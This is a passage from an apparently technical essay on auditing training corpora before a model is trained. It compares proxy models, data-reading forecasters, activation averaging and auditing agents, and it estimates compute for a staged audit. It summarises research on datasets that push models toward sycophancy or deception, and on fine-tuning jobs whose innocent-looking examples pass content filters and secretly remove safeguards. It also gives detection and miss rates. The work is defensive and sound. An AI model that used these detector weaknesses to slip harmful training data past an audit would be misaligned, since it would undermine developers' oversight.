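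Cutting the corpus into smaller slices doesn't increase the compute needed for training, since the slices still add up to one corpus. But each slice has its own proxy to test. With a million slices of a million tokens each, the 50 multiple-choice probes would add 20% to the training compute instead of 2%, and each slice would contain less evidence.

It seems best to spend the compute budget in stages. The small proxy trains once on every slice, and the proxies from other slices serve as controls. The auditor sets the threshold so that 5% of slices go on to a second stage, with five new runs on each slice and five on a matched control. This stage uses half as much compute as the first. Ten runs of the 14-billion-parameter proxy on each of 200 nominated slices add another 3,700 A100-hours. The total is about 38,000 A100-hours, or 1.7% of the compute used to train the target, excluding paraphrasing,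 probing and grading.

This plan would still miss evidence spread over several slices. Training on every pair of 100,000 slices would take five billion runs. If merging works for inferred facts at all, the method of Na and colleagues could reuse the first-stage adapters, which would take up about 3.5 terabytes, but the auditor would still have to test every merged pair. The multiple-choice probes take 16 seconds per pair, so testing five billion pairs would take ten times as long as training the target. Testing all 499,500 pairs of the 1,000 most suspicious slices would take about 2,300 hours.

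## Predicting effects from the data without training a proxy

An auditor could avoid training proxies if a person or a language model could predict a dataset's effects by reading it. In Ye and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol identified a side effect of the dataset it had read in 86% of trials, compared with 63% for machine-learning researchers and 50% for guessing. But on a fifth of the full collection, all three language models that read the data missed the intended behaviour, even though they chose from a list of only eight.

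### Forecasting by reading

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this idea. It includes over 5,000 forecasting questions built from 17 target models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception. For each question, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given behaviour.

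They fine-tuned the models to get the answers. Ten of the datasets each showed one behaviour in one field, such as flattery in business advice. Six contained harmless questions and answers. The other 16 came from two real post-training collections, and in most of them bad examples made up 10% to 50% of the data. Before and after fine-tuning, each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions per behaviour, 20 times each. One of the four options in each question showed the behaviour. An increase in how often the model chose that option counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after fine-tuning on harmless data.

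The test used the five most capable models and nine datasets, all held out from the forecasters' training. The behaviour increased in 95 of the 426 test cases. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the behaviour increased than to one where it didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

When asked directly for forecasts, 17 frontier models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. They saw 100 rows of each dataset. Showing two of the models 200 or 350 rows made their forecasts slightly worse. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448. An open model fine-tuned on the outcomes of earlier training runs reached 0.682.

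A system that split up the task did better. First, GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 rows, searches for suspicious patterns and writes a report of at most 200 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some raw rows, and rates from 0 to 100 how coherently the data push a model towards each behaviour. A logistic regression turns four numbers into a forecast:

log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

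Here α is how often the behaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs, γ is the rating for this behaviour, B is the highest rating for any behaviour, and b is how often the model chose the bad option before fine-tuning. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. When all four are average, the forecast is 12%. If γ and B are both one standard deviation higher, it is 48%. (The two ratings almost always rise together, so the negative weight on γ is not a finding about coherent data.)

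This system scored 0.801, the best result in the study. Without the two ratings, and so without reading the data, it scored 0.736. Reading the data helps more than this gap suggests, because much of the 0.736 comes from knowing which behaviours are common. When Chen and colleagues compared datasets for one behaviour at a time, reading the data raised the average score from 0.700 to 0.792.

A score of 0.801 is still low for screening a corpus. On a test set balanced between increases and non-increases, the system was right 69.7% of the time. Suppose it catches 70% of dangerous slices and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones. If 5% of slices are dangerous, it will flag 32% of the corpus, and only 11% of what it flags will be dangerous.

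### Forecasts based on weaker models

The same benchmark contains the closest published test of the proxy idea. Three frontier models made forecasts from the usual information plus a table of results from weaker models fine-tuned on the same dataset. The table gave each weaker model's rate of the behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and whether the change counted as an increase. Adding it raised the frontier models' AUROC from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table, and including more than about seven made the forecasts slightly worse.

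These forecasters still did worse than the regression, which used no training results from the dataset in question. For this task, a developer should therefore start by reading the data rather than training a proxy. It is less clear how much the result counts against proxies in general.

A language model had to interpret the table without training in how much weight to give it, while the regression had learned its weights from 2,336 past outcomes. This difference probably explains only part of the gap. When Chen and colleagues put the regression's four numbers in a prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 0.785, nearly as high as the regression, though its probabilities were much less accurate. But the forecasters with the table also lacked the auditor's report and the base rate for each behaviour. A fairer test, which the paper doesn't report, would add the weaker models' results to the regression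 as a fifth number.

The table could also be sparse, because the researchers had not fine-tuned every weaker model on every dataset. A slice audit would train proxies specifically for the audit, with repeated runs and matched controls.

More importantly, the test measured behaviours, using multiple-choice questions. The bad examples in the data openly displayed those behaviours, which favours a method based on reading. If no document displays what the model will learn, the ratings should contribute little, but a proxy can still respond to the data. The result is therefore weak evidence about depots, though it is good evidence against training proxies to detect flattery in a dataset full of flattering answers.

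### Adding the data's average to an untrained model

Another approach runs the documents through a model without updating its weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, record the model's activations at the last word fragment of each training example and average them over the dataset. They then ask the model test questions while adding this average to its activations at every layer:

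ã = a + c · (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ,

where a is the layer's normal activation, hᵢ is its activation for training example i, and c sets the strength. If the dataset pushes the model towards some preference, the average may contain a faint trace of it, and adding the average should make the preference show up in the answers.

Most of the tests used data that had passed filters for any mention of the preference, such as number sequences from a model told to love pandas. Keyword searches and a GPT-4o judge found nothing in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

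| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction but misses most of the effect, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The researchers tried strengths from 0 to 8 and used the one that brought out the behaviour most while the model still wrote coherently. A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so this rule can almost never predict a decrease. This also weakens the safety results. The method correctly predicted that four datasets would make the model give more unsafe answers, but a forecaster that always predicted an increase would have done as well.

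The method uses about 20% as much GPU time as fine-tuning and testing. On the panda data, it took 449 seconds instead of 2,519 for Qwen3-14B, and 708 instead of 7,371 for Gemma 3 12B. Four examples were enough to raise the predicted preference for Reagan from 9.4% to 15.6%. But every example in that dataset came from the same biased source, and Wang, Xu and colleagues did not test mixtures of biased and ordinary data.

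It also needs access to the model's activations, which most outside auditors of proprietary models do not have. A developer has that access, but the target model does not exist before pretraining, so the developer would have to use a smaller model's activations. That again raises the question of whether results from small models hold for large ones.

Related methods look for particular concepts in the activations. *Persona vectors* (2025) measures how strongly a dataset activates the directions for traits such as flattery, and reports that this predicts which traits a model will pick up. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) reports predicting, with an R² of 0.9, what preference training will amplify. Goodfire sells the tool, but its examples are useful because they include behaviour nobody would have thought to test. In a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs, the tool found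 a cluster that taught models to write a genre of fan fiction in which fish die of a bad smell, although the preferred answers in that cluster were already examples of the genre.

### Agents that inspect the data and the trained model

An auditor can also give an agent both the dataset and the model trained on it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) did this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* to find customers' fine-tuning jobs that secretly remove a model's safeguards. Their agent could read the data, question the original and fine-tuned models, and run safety tests, and it then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones, auditing each job 20 times. The individual examples in the harmful jobs looked innocent enough to pass content filters.

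With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false alarm rate of 1%. Reading the data was the most useful tool by itself, with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.563 for questioning the models alone. An agent that hadn't read the data usually didn't know what to ask. Egler and colleagues also found that the agent missed a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were bad when it viewed a few examples at a time. It caught the dataset when other models summarised every row in chunks and then combined the summaries.

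Audits of the same job varied a lot, so the researchers also had a lead agent review ten separate audits before giving a score. When the agents had only the tools for reading data and questioning models, this raised the detection rate at zero false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

This design suits a slice audit if a proxy replaces the customer's model. The freight records concern numbered depots and distances, so an agent that has read them can ask the proxy where each depot is, instead of asking the general questions that some AuditBench agents asked. The proxy's answers then provide evidence about what a model learns from the records.

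### Latents that readers miss

None of these studies tests whether a method can predict that a model will infer an unstated fact. In the ten datasets written to display a behaviour, GPT-5 had checked that every answer displayed it, so reading 100 rows is almost as informative as reading 1,000. No small sample is as informative when the documents reveal a fact only in aggregate, because each one is harmless and nearly uninformative by itself.

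How much a sample loses depends on the latent. Suppose a reader samples 150 documents from each of the following slices:

- The freight slice has 2,000 records, so the sample contains about 30 distances from Depot 4471. That is plenty to find Cairo with a map.
- A slice of 1,000 flips, divided equally among four coins, yields about 38 flips per coin. An ideal observer would confuse a bias of 0.7 with one of 0.8 about a quarter of the time.
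- If the inference needs two particular documents out of 1,000, the sample contains both about 2% of the time.
- If the 400 distances are scattered through 780,000 documents, the sample contains none of them 93% of the time.

A model can have the right documents and still fail to infer what they imply, as GPT-3.5 did on Locations when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. A current agent could use code to calculate the depot's location from 30 distances, which would take less compute and be more accurate than training a proxy to infer it. But the agent would do this only if it looked for a location in the data. Reading the data is therefore probably the better method when someone already suspects a latent and can calculate it, while proxies are more useful for patterns that a reader would not think to look for.

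Summarising every document solves the sampling problem but loses detail. A summary of 50 freight records might mention distances from numbered depots but would almost certainly omit the distances themselves, which are needed to work out the location. The final summary could still prompt an agent to go back to the records and calculate it.

Averaging activations may lose the same information. Suppose one depot is about 1,000 km from London and 6,000 km from Nairobi, which fits northern Italy. Another is 6,000 km from London and 1,000 km from Nairobi, which fits Ethiopia. If the model represents the city and the distance separately, the two pairs of records have the same average. The experiments with Gemma on the Locations task showed that a single vector can carry a latent, but that vector was found by training. The averaging method would work only if the activation for each record already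 contained some hint of where the depot might be. An auditor could check this with little compute by running the method on the Locations data, but nobody seems to have done so.

Reading the data can also take more compute than training a proxy on it. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to read each token, while training the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy uses about 10¹⁰ per token. Having the large model read an entire corpus would therefore take about 20 times as much compute as training the proxy on it once. Reading can save compute by covering only a sample, using a smaller model, or avoiding the repeated training runs that a proxy needs.

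### A staged audit

These methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use the ones that take little compute to decide where to train proxies. The plan below is for the trillion-token corpus used in the cost estimates, divided into 100,000 slices of 10 million tokens each.

The first stage covers every slice. A simple program lists names and codes that recur in many documents but that no document identifies, which would be enough to find Depot 4471. A large language model then reads 150 documents of about 1,000 tokens each from every slice. The auditor should ask it which unstated facts the documents might jointly imply, because asking whether they look harmful would miss the freight records. The model also writes probes for each fact it suspects. The developer adds slices built around conclusions it already fears, and the 2,000 most suspicious slices go on to the next stage.

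In the second stage, the auditor trains small proxies on those 2,000 slices and on 1,000 chosen at random from the rest. Each slice gets five real runs and five matched controls, and an agent reads the slice and then questions the proxies. The auditor retests any apparent effect with fresh runs, because comparing five real runs with five controls across 3,000 slices would produce about 12 false alarms on a single probe.

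The random slices let the developer estimate how many effects the first stage missed. Suppose that effects hold up in 100 of the 2,000 suspicious slices and in three of the 1,000 random ones. About 0.3% of the other 98,000 slices, or 294, would then show an effect if tested, so the first stage would have found 100 out of roughly 394, or 25%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three random cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 62%. Even so, it would help the developer decide whether to trust the first stage or train a proxy on every slice.

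The third stage uses a larger proxy, here with 14 billion parameters, on 200 slices. These include every slice with a confirmed effect, because the target model may not make the same inferences as the small proxy. They should also include slices where the small proxy fitted the data but failed the probes, and some that appeared clean. If the larger proxy shows effects on the last group, the small one was too weak, and its other clean results are less trustworthy.

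| Stage | Slices | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Large model reads 150 documents per slice | 100,000 | 6,700 |
| Ten runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy | 3,000 | 6,800 |
| Ten runs of the 14-billion-parameter proxy | 200 | 3,700 |

The total is about 17,200 A100-hours, excluding paraphrasing, probing and repeats. That is less than 1% of the compute needed to train the target, and less than half of what the earlier plan needed, which began by training a small proxy on every slice. The drawback is that a latent no reader would suspect is tested only if its slice is in the random sample.

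After confirming an effect, the developer has to decide which documents to remove, and forecasts have been less reliable for this. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose 244 of 1,000 ordinary chat examples to remove, then compared the result with removing 244 at random. The targeted removal left much less bad behaviour than the random one in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, but more in GPT-4.1. An auditor should therefore retrain the proxy on the edited slice and, separately, on a copy of the original slice with the same number of documents removed at random. The edit should be accepted only if the proxy trained on the edited slice no longer makes the inference and the one trained on the randomly reduced copy still does.
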